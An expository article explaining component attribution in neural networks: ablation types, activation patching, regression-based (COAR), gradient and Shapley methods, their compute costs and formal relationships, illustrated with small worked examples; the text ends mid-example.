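# Attributing Neural Network Predictions to Internal Components by Regression and Ablation

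## Components, ablation and the scores given to components

Component attribution is a family of methods for explaining a trained neural network's output by scoring how much each internal part, or component, contributed to one prediction. A score might measure how much a particular filter in an image classifier added to the answer "cat", or how much one part of a language model contributed to the prediction of a certain next word. Researchers usually compute the scores by disabling components and recording how the output changes. They use the scores to find the components behind a behaviour, and sometimes to decide which ones to switch off to change it. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare component attribution with feature attribution, which scores parts of the input such as pixels,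 and data attribution, which scores training examples. They argue that all three share the same techniques (perturbation, gradients, linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score.

### Components

A graph can represent a network's computation, with nodes that perform operations and edges that carry results between them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call every node with its own parameters a component. Their simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Each weight is a component and each product is that component's contribution, so the contributions fully explain the prediction. Deep networks are harder to explain because the output of one component is the input of another.

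A convolution filter is a small grid of weights that an image network slides across a picture or the output of an earlier layer. At each location, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a map with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. Shah and colleagues count 2,306 filters in a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and 22,720 in the larger ResNet-50.

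An attention head belongs to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Every layer updates that vector by adding something to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, collects information from those positions, and adds the result at the current one. In the field's shorthand, the head reads from the residual stream and writes to it. If x is the stream at the start of a layer with twelve heads, the stream after the attention step is

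x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

where each h is the output of one head. Blocks of another type, called MLPs, add their outputs in the same way. At the end a rescaling step and a matrix turn the stream into one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit; the higher the logit, the more probable the token.

Each head's output is added to the residual stream as one term in a sum, and this term affects the logits directly. It also affects them indirectly, because later heads take the stream as input. Deleting one head's term therefore also changes the terms that later heads add.

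The researcher chooses what counts as one component. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 components if each head counts as one. Shah and colleagues instead divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used heads as components but counted the same head at two token positions as two components. Finer components locate a behaviour more precisely but take more computation to score.

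### The output function and the names task

Components are scored with respect to a single number, the output f(z), where z is an example, meaning an input together with its correct answer. For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 5.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The margin is 5.1 − 3.8 = 1.3, which is positive because the classifier is right. If an ablation changes the cat logit to 4.0 and the dog logit to 4.6, the margin becomes −0.6 and the classifier answers "dog". An ablation can also change which wrong class has the highest logit. If it left cat at 5.1, lowered dog to 2.0 and raised fox to 4.5, the margin would be 5.1 − 4.5 = 0.6.

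Researchers who study language models more often use the logit difference between two tokens chosen in advance. The best-known case is indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. In a sentence that begins "When Mary and John got to the park, John handed a ball to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. If the logit of "Mary" is 16.0 and that of "John" is 12.5, the logit difference is 3.5. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other name.

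The logit difference ignores every token except the two names. A head that raises the logits of both names equally does not change it, even if GPT-2 small would not produce a name without that head. Wang and colleagues also report that the model assigned the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

Much later research uses this task, partly because Wang and colleagues traced it to a circuit, a subgraph of 26 heads that accounts for most of GPT-2 small's performance on it. Two groups of heads in the circuit have effects of opposite sign. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head) copy the name they attend to into the output, which raises its logit. Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, even though it is the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid a high loss when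 it is wrong.

### Four ways to switch a component off

To ablate a component is to override its weights, or else its activation, the value it computes on a given input. Shah and colleagues override weights; Wang and colleagues override activations. Either way some value has to stand in for the old one, because the rest of the network still takes an input from that place. Let a(x) be the activation on input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common replacements:

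- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of a(x).
- Mean ablation puts in the average of the activation over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from the set.
- Counterfactual ablation puts in the activation from an edited copy of x, one that keeps most of x but lacks the information the task depends on. For the sentence about Mary and John, the copy has the same wording with random, distinct names.

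The terminology is not settled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for ablation with the paired, edited copy, which is called counterfactual ablation in the list above.

Zero is the easiest replacement value to implement but the hardest to justify. Wang and colleagues point out that it is arbitrary, because later parts of the network may depend on a component's average activation as a built-in constant, which zeroing removes along with the component's information. They found that zeroing gave noisy results. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zero is typically outside the range of values that a network produces, unless the network was trained with whole layers dropped at random. Zeroing a filter's weights also does not always make its output zero. In a ResNet, a normalisation step after each convolution subtracts a stored average, so a filter whose weights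 are all zero still passes on a constant that is generally not zero.

Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their ordinary values than zero ablation does. They delete only the information that varies across the reference set and preserve whatever is constant in it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate one task from, for instance, general grammar. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation deletes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every sentence in their own task repeats a name and an average over those sentences would have preserved the repetition. They averaged separately for each template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

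Mean ablation and resampling can give different results because mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resampling inserts many real activations and averages their effects. Suppose a component's activation is −2 on half the inputs and +2 on the other half, and the next step turns negative numbers into zero. The mean activation is 0, so mean ablation gives 0 after that step. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1.

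All four methods replace the component's activation rather than removing the component. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. In deletion, the network loses the information the activation carried about the input. In spoofing, the new value carries information of its own. For example, if a head that carries "Mary" is given the activation it had on a sentence about Anna, later heads receive evidence for Anna. If other heads still carry "Mary", the mixture may match no sentence in the training data, and later activations can become incoherent. Counterfactual ablation limits such clashes by changing as little of the input as possible, though a value computed from an edited copy of x may still carry information about x. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that does the least damage on average. They reason that any further damage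 from another uninformative value must be due to spoofing.

Shah and colleagues accept the same limit in a remark titled "Ablation is not removal". They say that an ablation systematically shifts the activations away from their usual distribution, and that component attribution aims to predict how that shift affects the output. This aim is modest, and it seems the right one to judge the scores by. But it makes every score depend on the replacement value. Suppose a weight in a linear model is 3, its input is 2 and the average input is 5. The component contributes 6 to the output. Zero ablation lowers the output by 6, while mean ablation replaces the 6 with 15 and raises the output by 9. In experiments on real networks, the choice of ablation also changes the scores.

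### From ablated outputs to scores

The component counterfactual f(z, C′) is the value of the output function on example z after ablating every component in the set C′, and f(z, ∅) is the output of the intact network. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ such sets, about 2 × 10⁴³. This is too many to compute all the outputs, so one has to approximate them.

The linear one is what Shah and colleagues call a component attribution. It gives each component i a score wᵢ and adds a constant b:

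g(C′) = b + the sum of wᵢ over all components outside C′

Every component has a switch that is 1 when the component is kept and 0 when it is ablated, and g multiplies each score by its switch. For the heads of GPT-2 small, 145 numbers take the place of 10⁴³. Each example sentence has its own set of 145. A researcher can obtain them by ablating one component at a time or, as Shah and colleagues do, by linear regression on the outputs of many randomly ablated copies of the model.

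A network with three components, A, B and C, might have a margin of 4 when intact, scores of 3, −1 and 1, and a constant of 1. With everything kept, g is 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which matches the intact margin. The prediction is 1 without A, 5 without B, and −1 + 1 = 0 without both A and C. But if the real margin is 1 without A, 3 without C and −2 without both, no choice of scores fits all the outputs, because removing A and C together lowers the margin by 6, while removing each alone lowers it by only 3 and 1. Such interactions are common in deep networks, where components feed one another. Shah and colleagues concede that the linear form is wrong as a description and that nothing guarantees in advance that it will predict well, so they defend it on empirical grounds.

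### Which way the sign points

From here on, 1 means that a component is kept. A positive score means that ablating the component lowers the output, and a negative score means the reverse. With this convention, the score from a single ablation is the output before ablation minus the output after it. Component A scores 4 − 1 = 3, and component B scores 4 − 5 = −1.

Defining a component's score as the output after ablation minus the output before reverses every sign, so A, B and C get −3, 1 and −1. These scores still work if one adds the scores of the ablated components to the intact output. Without A and C, that gives 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 again. Adding up the reversed scores of the kept components instead gives wrong predictions. With the constant at zero, the predicted margins for the three-component network are −3 when intact, 0 without A, and 1 without A and C, so they rise while the additive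 values fall from 4 to 1 to 0.

The 2024 preprint by Shah and colleagues combines these two choices. It defines the leave-one-out baseline, which scores each component by ablating it alone, as output after ablation minus output before. Its appendix then predicts the effect of joint ablations by setting the constant to zero and summing the scores of the kept components. The version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same formula in both the main text and the appendix. If Shah and colleagues had computed the baseline that way, and if single effects add up even roughly, its predictions would correlate negatively with the true outputs, because the scores have the wrong sign and the missing constant doesn't affect correlation. Yet the correlations they report for leave-one-out are all positive, from 0.10 to 0.65 across three image classifiers. The most likely explanation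 is a notation error, with the subtraction done the right way round in the experiments, in which case the comparison between methods stands. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the released code could confirm or refute it.

The regression equation in the conference version has a similar oddity. It prints a vector of the kind that usually marks ablated components with 1, but the next line describes a vector that marks them with 0. Taken literally, the equation would also reverse the signs of the regression coefficients. The editing procedure in the same work makes the intended convention clear. It raises the output on chosen examples by ablating the components with the most negative scores, which makes sense only if 1 means kept.

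The choice of output function can also reverse a score's sign. Shah and colleagues allow f to be a loss, a measure of error, and a positive score then means that the component makes the prediction worse. Li and Janson measure importance as loss after ablation minus loss before. The order of subtraction cancels the reversal caused by using a loss, so a large positive value marks a component that the network needs. But they compute the loss against the intact model's predictions, not the correct answers. Any change from those predictions therefore counts as damage, even if it brings the output closer to the correct answer, so the sign of the measure does not distinguish a name mover head from a negative name mover head.

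Suppose a method gives an attention head a score of −1 on one sentence. The score could be the effect of ablating that head alone, the average effect over many states in which other heads are also ablated, or a gradient estimate made without running the ablation. Checking the score against interventions means testing whether the output rises by about 1 when the head is ablated, both alone and together with other heads. The score's sign and size also depend on the replacement value, the rival answer in the output function and the assumption about how effects add up. A different choice for any of these could bring the score closer to zero or make it positive.

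## How component scores are computed

Every method is based on how the network's output on an example changes when some components are turned off. The methods differ in which ablations they run, if any, and in how they turn the outputs into one score per component. The compute they need depends on the number of forward passes, each of which runs the network on one input, and backward passes, each of which computes gradients and takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

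Consider the version of the network with components A, B and C that includes an interaction. With B always on, its margin is 4 when the network is intact, 1 without A, 3 without C and −2 without both A and C.

### Ablating one component at a time

The oldest method is to remove one component and measure how much worse the network does. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky used it in *Skeletonization* to shrink a trained network by scoring every unit, deleting the least relevant one and repeating. They rejected judging a unit by its outgoing weights because the effects of large weights can cancel out, the receiving units may be saturated, and a constant could replace a unit whose activity hardly varies. In one of their examples, a network needed only the first of its four inputs. The trained weights were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, with the second and third well above zero because those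 inputs were correlated with the answer. The relevance score was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others.

Mozer and Smolensky define relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. For an output function such as the margin, where higher is better, the equivalent is the single-ablation effect:

wᵢ = f(z, ∅) − f(z, {i})

In the small network, A scores 3 and C scores 1. Neither score uses the output of −2 that the network gives when both are ablated. Scoring N components on one example takes N + 1 forward passes, one for the intact network and one for each ablation.

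### Activation patching: noising and denoising

Activation patching is single ablation with a replacement value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The researcher measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change, then repeats the second run for each other component.

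The two prompts share a language and grammar, and both ask for a location. A component that handles only these shared features has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the components that represent the language. A patching score therefore always depends on how the two chosen prompts differ.

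One prompt, the clean one, produces the behaviour under study, and the other is the corrupted one. Noising copies one corrupted activation into the clean run, to test whether the behaviour needs that component. It is the same intervention as counterfactual ablation. Denoising copies one clean activation into the corrupted run, to test whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour. The scores are

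noising: f(clean run) − f(clean run with component i corrupted)

denoising: f(corrupted run with component i restored) − f(corrupted run)

A positive noising or denoising score indicates that a component supports the behaviour, but one score can be 1 when the other is 0. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. In an AND gate, the output is 1 only if both components are clean. Noising either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, a score of 1, but denoising either one leaves the output at 0 because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, one clean component is enough, so noising either one has no effect, while denoising either one raises the output from 0 to 1. The AND pattern can arise when one attention head depends on another, and the OR pattern when heads are redundant. A noising score of zero is therefore weak evidence on its own that a component is irrelevant.

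A late component's denoising score can include the effects of earlier components, because its activation in the clean run was computed from clean earlier layers. Restoring that one activation can bring back the whole behaviour even while important earlier components remain corrupted.

### Regression on random ablations

Single ablation examines only networks with one component missing. Shah and colleagues designed COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", to predict what happens when many are missing at once. For one example z, it works as follows:

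1. Draw a random set of components that makes up a fixed share α of the total, the ablation fraction.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the network on z and record the output.
3. Repeat with new random sets until there are m trials. Each trial gives a row of N switches (1 for kept, 0 for ablated) and one output y.
4. Choose the scores w and the constant b that minimise the sum, over all trials, of (b + the scores of the kept components − y)².

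In the small network, the output is 4 with A and C both on, 1 with only A off, 3 with only C off and −2 with both off. Least squares on these four cases gives A a coefficient of 4, C a coefficient of 2 and a constant of −1.5. A's coefficient is the average output with A on, (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, minus the average with A off, (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. It is higher than A's single-ablation effect of 3 because removing A lowers the output by 5 when C is already off. The predictions are 4.5, 0.5, 2.5 and −1.5, each 0.5 away from the actual output.

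For real networks one has to sample the settings. Shah and colleagues used these samples for their three image models:

| Model | Components | Ablation fraction | Ablated per trial | Trials (m) | Trials with a given component off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | about 231 | 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 1,136 | 100,000 | about 5,000 |
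| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | about 4,147 | 200,000 | about 10,000 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a larger collection in a thousand classes. The GPT-2 experiment used 200,000 trials at an ablation fraction of 2.5%. The experiment on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, used 100,000 trials at the same fraction. Each block of ten weight vectors in Phi-2 counted as one component, for a total of 55,552.

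The method needs thousands of trials because each trial mixes the effect of one filter with the effects of hundreds of others, and only averaging over the trials can separate them.

Setting a filter's weights to zero does not depend on the input, so one ablated copy of the network can process every image in the test set. The rows of switches are then the same for all images, and only the recorded outputs differ. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a researcher needs 50,000 ablated copies in total rather than 50,000 per image. Every image still has to go through every copy, so the number of forward passes stays at 500 million. Copies can also be shared under mean ablation if the average is a fixed constant, but not when patching from a paired prompt, because each example has its own replacement values.

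#### Penalties and small coefficients

Shah and colleagues write the regression as plain least squares, but they solve it with fast-l1, a package named after the penalty used in the lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients to the squared error. When the switches are uncorrelated and on a common scale, this moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.02, a coefficient of 0.05 becomes 0.03, and one of −0.01 becomes 0. The elastic net also penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks the remaining ones further, in proportion to their size. With either method, a component with a small real effect may therefore get a coefficient of zero, and the nonzero coefficients tend to be too small in magnitude.

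Some such penalty is unavoidable when there are few trials. Shah and colleagues also tried samples up to ten times smaller. A fifth of the ResNet-50 sample is 20,000 trials for 22,720 unknown coefficients, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the data perfectly. The penalty (or the solver's starting point) determines which set the regression returns.

Even with plenty of trials, the procedure as printed leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Every trial ablates the same number of components, so every row contains the same number of 1s, and adding a fixed amount to all the scores while subtracting a matching amount from b changes no predictions. Suppose that each of 100 components adds exactly 1 to the output and every trial ablates 10 of them, so the output is always 90. Scores of 1 with a constant of 0 fit perfectly, and so do scores of 0 with a constant of 90. A lasso penalty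 on the scores leads to the second solution, even though every component contributes to the output.

This ambiguity can change the signs of coefficients near zero, but not the ranking of the components. A slightly negative coefficient may belong to a component that helps, but less than most. The shift is roughly the average effect of a component, which is probably tiny in a network with thousands of them, so large coefficients should keep their signs. Varying the ablation fraction from trial to trial would remove the ambiguity.

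#### LIME and datamodels

Regressing outputs on random switches is an older idea than COAR. Zhang and colleagues' survey of attribution methods groups COAR with LIME, a 2016 method for scoring parts of an input, and datamodels, a 2022 method for scoring training examples. In LIME, each switch includes or excludes an input feature, such as a word or an image patch, and a sparse linear model approximates the network's behaviour around that one input. In datamodels, each switch includes or excludes a training example, and the output comes from a model trained on the chosen subset. Ilyas worked on both datamodels and COAR, and the two methods use nearly the same regression. Datamodels needs much more computation, though, because each trial requires training a network, while a COAR trial only requires running one.

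### Gradient approximations

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a weight or activation changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every weight and activation in the network. Gradient methods estimate an ablation's effect without running it by multiplying each gradient by the change the ablation would make to that weight or activation.

Mozer and Smolensky used a gradient to estimate the effect of removing each unit, which avoids a separate run for each one. They imagined multiplying the activity of unit i by a coefficient αᵢ, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is removed. Their estimate of the unit's relevance is the negative of the slope of the error with respect to αᵢ at αᵢ = 1. The estimate relies on the error changing at that rate all the way to αᵢ = 0. By the chain rule, the slope equals the unit's activation times the gradient of the error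 with respect to that activation.

Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error function matters. The slope of the usual squared error approaches zero as the output approaches its target, so in a well-trained network even essential units get scores near zero. They therefore scored units with absolute error, though they still trained with squared error. The logit difference also avoids the problem, because its slope does not approach zero just because the answer is right.

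The parameter version is one of the baselines that Shah and colleagues compare with COAR. They call it gradient-times-parameter, and it multiplies the gradient with respect to a component's weights by the change in those weights under ablation. The printed formula has the same sign problem as their leave-one-out formula. With the sign reversed, the score under zero ablation is simply

wᵢ ≈ θᵢ · ∂f/∂θᵢ

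where θᵢ stands for the component's weights and the dot multiplies them one by one with their gradients and adds up the products.

#### Attribution patching

Attribution patching makes the same approximation to activation patching. If component i has activation aᵢ in the clean run and aᵢ′ in the corrupted run, its estimated noising score is

wᵢ ≈ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂f/∂aᵢ

with the gradient from the clean run. *AtP* (2024) counts two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to score all the components on that pair of prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, recommended the method for exploration, as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous techniques to test. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies it to the connections between components and ranks them by the absolute value of the score. That ranking finds connections with large estimated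 effects but no longer separates those that raise the output from those that lower it.

The formula would be exact if the output depended linearly on the activation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses a case where it fails badly. Suppose a unit has the value 2 and the next step caps values at 1, so the output is 1. A small change to the unit doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting the unit to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

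Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a Taylor series. If δ is the change in the activation, then

f(a + δ) − f(a) = ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where ∇f is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Their correction adds the second, at a cost of one forward and two backward passes. For large changes they divide δ into K smaller steps and correct each one. The second term differs for each component, though, and patching a component for real takes only one forward pass. It is hard to see where the correction saves anything unless many components can share the extra computation. It would not help in the capped example either, because there the second derivative is also zero.

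A compromise that takes less compute is to run a few exact measurements and use them to adjust the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this with 256 measurements per layer on a single prompt. They use some of these measurements on a sample of components with small, medium and large estimates, and the rest on the components with the largest estimates. They then use the median error in the sample to correct the estimate of every component they did not measure. If a component's estimate is 0.01 and the correction is −0.03, its final score is −0.02, so the sign of a small score can come from the errors of other components.

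#### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of slopes along a path. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a version of it for internal features, with ten points between the actual activation a and a baseline a′ of zero:

wᵢ ≈ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · (average of ∂f/∂aᵢ at K points between a′ and a)

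In the capped example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½, so the formula gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true effect. For a component that moves along the path alone, the formula approaches the exact ablation effect as K grows, but K runs for one component take more computation than the ablation itself. Moving many activations together saves computation. Their scores then add up to the effect of replacing all of them at once, but an individual score may not equal that component's single-ablation effect.

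Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe another version, which moves the input from one prompt to the other. Each step provides gradients for the components in all layers, whereas moving activations one layer at a time requires K steps for every layer. However, a component's activation may not change at a steady rate as the input moves, so multiplying its total change by an average slope can misjudge its contribution. Their own method instead learns by gradient descent which components to keep.

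Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, corrects for this. It moves the input from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. At each step it multiplies the gradient with respect to a neuron by the change in that neuron's activation since the last step, and it adds up the products. In the limit of small steps,

conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dt) dt

where F is the network's output, y is the neuron's activation, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline.

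Internal influence, an earlier measure, averages ∂F/∂y along the same path but leaves out the change in y. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this omission can reverse the sign. Suppose a neuron computes −x and the next step passes it on unchanged. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The conductance is −1, which matches the fall, but the internal influence is +1. Internal influence measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron, which doesn't show whether the neuron raised the output. Shah and colleagues include both measures as baselines and use their values directly as component scores. Neither was designed to predict the effect of zeroing weights, so both are at a disadvantage when compared on that task.

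Conductance at first required a lot of computation, because Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add special gradient operations to their software. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations take, so ordinary gradient operations are sufficient.

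### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, return to running real ablations but average over many different states of the network. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among its members. Imagine that the components join the network one after another in a random order. A component's score is the average change in performance at the moment it joins:

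φᵢ = average over all orderings of [V(S with i added) − V(S)]

S is the set of components added before i, and V is a performance measure such as accuracy on a set of images. The score therefore usually measures how i affects the network's overall performance, though V could also be the margin on a single image.

In the small network, A raises the margin from −2 to 3 if it joins before C, and from 1 to 4 if it joins after C. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, (5 + 3)/2 = 4. C's is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The two values sum to 6, the difference between the margin with both components and the margin with neither. Least squares gave the same values as coefficients, but with more than two components the two methods generally weight the possible states differently.

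The main network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, an image classifier called Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters. That is too many to test every ordering, so they sample orderings at random. For each one, they start with the full network, ablate the filters one by one by fixing each filter's output at its average, and record each resulting drop in accuracy on a batch of 128 images. Two shortcuts each reduce the computation by about a factor of ten.

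The first is to stop an ordering early. Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its performance, so removing more has little measurable effect. Once accuracy falls below 20%, Ghorbani and Zou record a zero for every remaining filter. In any one ordering, roughly nine filters in ten get a zero because of their position, so a filter's score is around a tenth of its average effect in networks that still work. The ranking of filters can stay the same, but the sizes of their scores are not comparable with single-ablation effects.

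The second shortcut treats sampling as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which one decides how to allocate a limited number of trials. Ghorbani and Zou look for the 100 filters with the highest scores. They keep a confidence interval for each filter's score and stop sampling the filter once the interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-highest score, so most samples go to filters near that boundary. Filters with strongly negative scores are ruled out early, and their scores are therefore estimated from relatively few samples unless the search is specifically for negative filters.

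Ghorbani and Zou put the total at about 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes, close to their figure of 4.6 × 10⁷ gradient computations for neuron conductance. The forward-pass figure is hard to reconstruct from the other numbers they report. They used 3,000 orderings, most of which stopped before 1,500 removals, which gives about 4.5 million ablated networks. With 128 images each, that is more than 500 million passes. The comparison also depends on how conductance is computed. They computed it separately for each filter, on 100 images with 50 steps per image. If one backward pass served all the filters, the same calculation would take 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

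### Forward and backward passes

For ResNet-50, single ablation takes 22,721 forward passes per image and COAR, as Shah and colleagues ran it, takes 100,000, about 4.4 times as many. COAR takes about 22 times as many passes as single ablation for their ResNet-18 and 2.4 times as many for their vision transformer. Gradient-times-parameter takes two passes in total, regardless of the number of components.

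The table shows the compute needed to score N components on one example, or on one pair of prompts for the patching methods. K is the number of steps along a path, m is the number of random trials, and T is the number of orderings.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | N + 1 | 0 |
| Activation patching, in one direction | N + 2 | 0 |
| Regression (COAR) | m, plus solving one regression | 0 |
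| Gradient times parameter change | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching with B exact measurements | B + 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients or conductance, moving the input | about K | about K |
| Neuron Shapley, full orderings | about T × N | 0 |
| Neuron Shapley, stopping after about a tenth of the components | about T × N / 10 | 0 |

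## What the scores mean: formal analysis

In the network with components A, B and C, A scores 3 under single ablation and 4 under both regression and Neuron Shapley. Each score is the average amount by which A raises the output. The scores differ only in which states of the other components the average covers.

### Regression coefficients as average effects

Let xᵢ be the switch of component i, which is 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose that each trial turns every component off with probability a, the ablation fraction, independently of all the others. (COAR's trials of fixed size affect the zero point of the scores but little else.) With enough trials, least squares finds the scores w and the constant b that minimise

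E[(f − b − the sum of all wᵢxᵢ)²]

where E is the average over random states of the network. The switches are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is the same as in a regression on that switch alone:

wᵢ = Cov(f, xᵢ) / Var(xᵢ)

The variance of a switch is a(1 − a). For the covariance, let f₁ be the average output with i on and f₀ the average output with i off. The overall average is (1 − a)f₁ + af₀, so

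Cov(f, xᵢ) = (1 − a)f₁ − (1 − a)[(1 − a)f₁ + af₀] = a(1 − a)(f₁ − f₀)

Dividing by the variance gives wᵢ = f₁ − f₀. Because the switches are independent, the states of the other components have the same distribution in both averages. So wᵢ is the average effect of turning component i on, taken over random states of the others.

The derivation doesn't assume that the network is linear. A linear model's coefficients can equal these average effects exactly even when the model predicts the outputs badly.

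*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives this result in the language of game theory, where the components are players and the output is the worth of a coalition. It calls the coefficient a weighted Banzhaf index. The ordinary Banzhaf index, best known as a measure of voting power, weights every combination of the other players equally, which corresponds to a = 50%. Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992 that it is the least-squares coefficient in that case.

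In the small network, A raises the output by 3 when C is on and by 5 when C is off. A's coefficient is therefore 3(1 − a) + 5a = 3 + 2a, where a is the ablation fraction. This is 3.2 when a is 10% and 4 when a is 50%. The earlier value of 4 came from weighting all four states equally.

### Single-ablation effects and Shapley values

As the ablation fraction a approaches 0, the other components are almost always on, and the coefficient approaches the single-ablation effect. For this approximation to hold, a has to be small compared with 1/N, where N is the number of components. With 2,306 filters and an ablation fraction of 10%, the probability that all the other filters are on is 0.9²³⁰⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶, so in practice the regression never samples the state that single ablation measures.

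The two scores can still be close if interactions are weak. Suppose components interact only in pairs, and let rᵢⱼ be the effect of ablating i and j together minus the sum of their single-ablation effects. Then

wᵢ = single-ablation effect of i + a × (the sum of rᵢⱼ over all other components j)

For A and C, the joint effect is 6 and the single effects are 3 and 1, so r is 2 and the formula again gives 3 + 2a. In a large network, the sum has thousands of terms. If a filter had an r of 0.001 with each of 2,305 others, its coefficient at a = 10% would differ from its single-ablation effect by 0.23. If some interactions were positive and others negative, they would partly cancel.

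Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive a similar formula for the influence of training tasks on a model. They tested it on a small classification problem with weak interactions, where the regression coefficients had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects of leaving out one training example at a time.

Averaging the coefficient over all values of a from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. We can show this by giving each component a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes the order of arrival random, as the Shapley value requires. If component i arrives at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t, independently of the rest. The average effect of adding i at time t is therefore the regression coefficient at a = 1 − t, and averaging over arrival times gives the Shapley value. Marichal and Mathonet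 state the result as an integral, building on work by the game theorist Guillermo Owen.

With two interacting components, the coefficient changes linearly with a, so its average equals its value at 50%, and A scores 4 under both methods. With three components, the two scores can differ. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components are on, and 0 otherwise. Turning a component on changes the output only when exactly one of the other two is on, which has probability 2a(1 − a). The single-ablation effect is 0, the coefficient at 50% is 0.5 and the Shapley value is 1/3. Pooling trials from all ablation fractions into a single regression gives a coefficient of 0.4.

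Owen's construction also shows what the scores add up to. It treats the average output as a function of each component's probability of being on, and wᵢ is the slope with respect to component i's probability. When all the probabilities rise together, the average output rises at a rate equal to the sum of the coefficients. As the probabilities go from 0 to 1, the total rise is the output with everything on minus the output with everything off, which equals the sum of the Shapley values. The coefficients at a single ablation fraction need not add up to this difference. In the two-of-three example at 50%, they add up to 1.5, although the output rises only from 0 to 1.

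### A redundant pair and a sign reversal

Suppose that either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce an output of 2:

f = 2 max(A, B)

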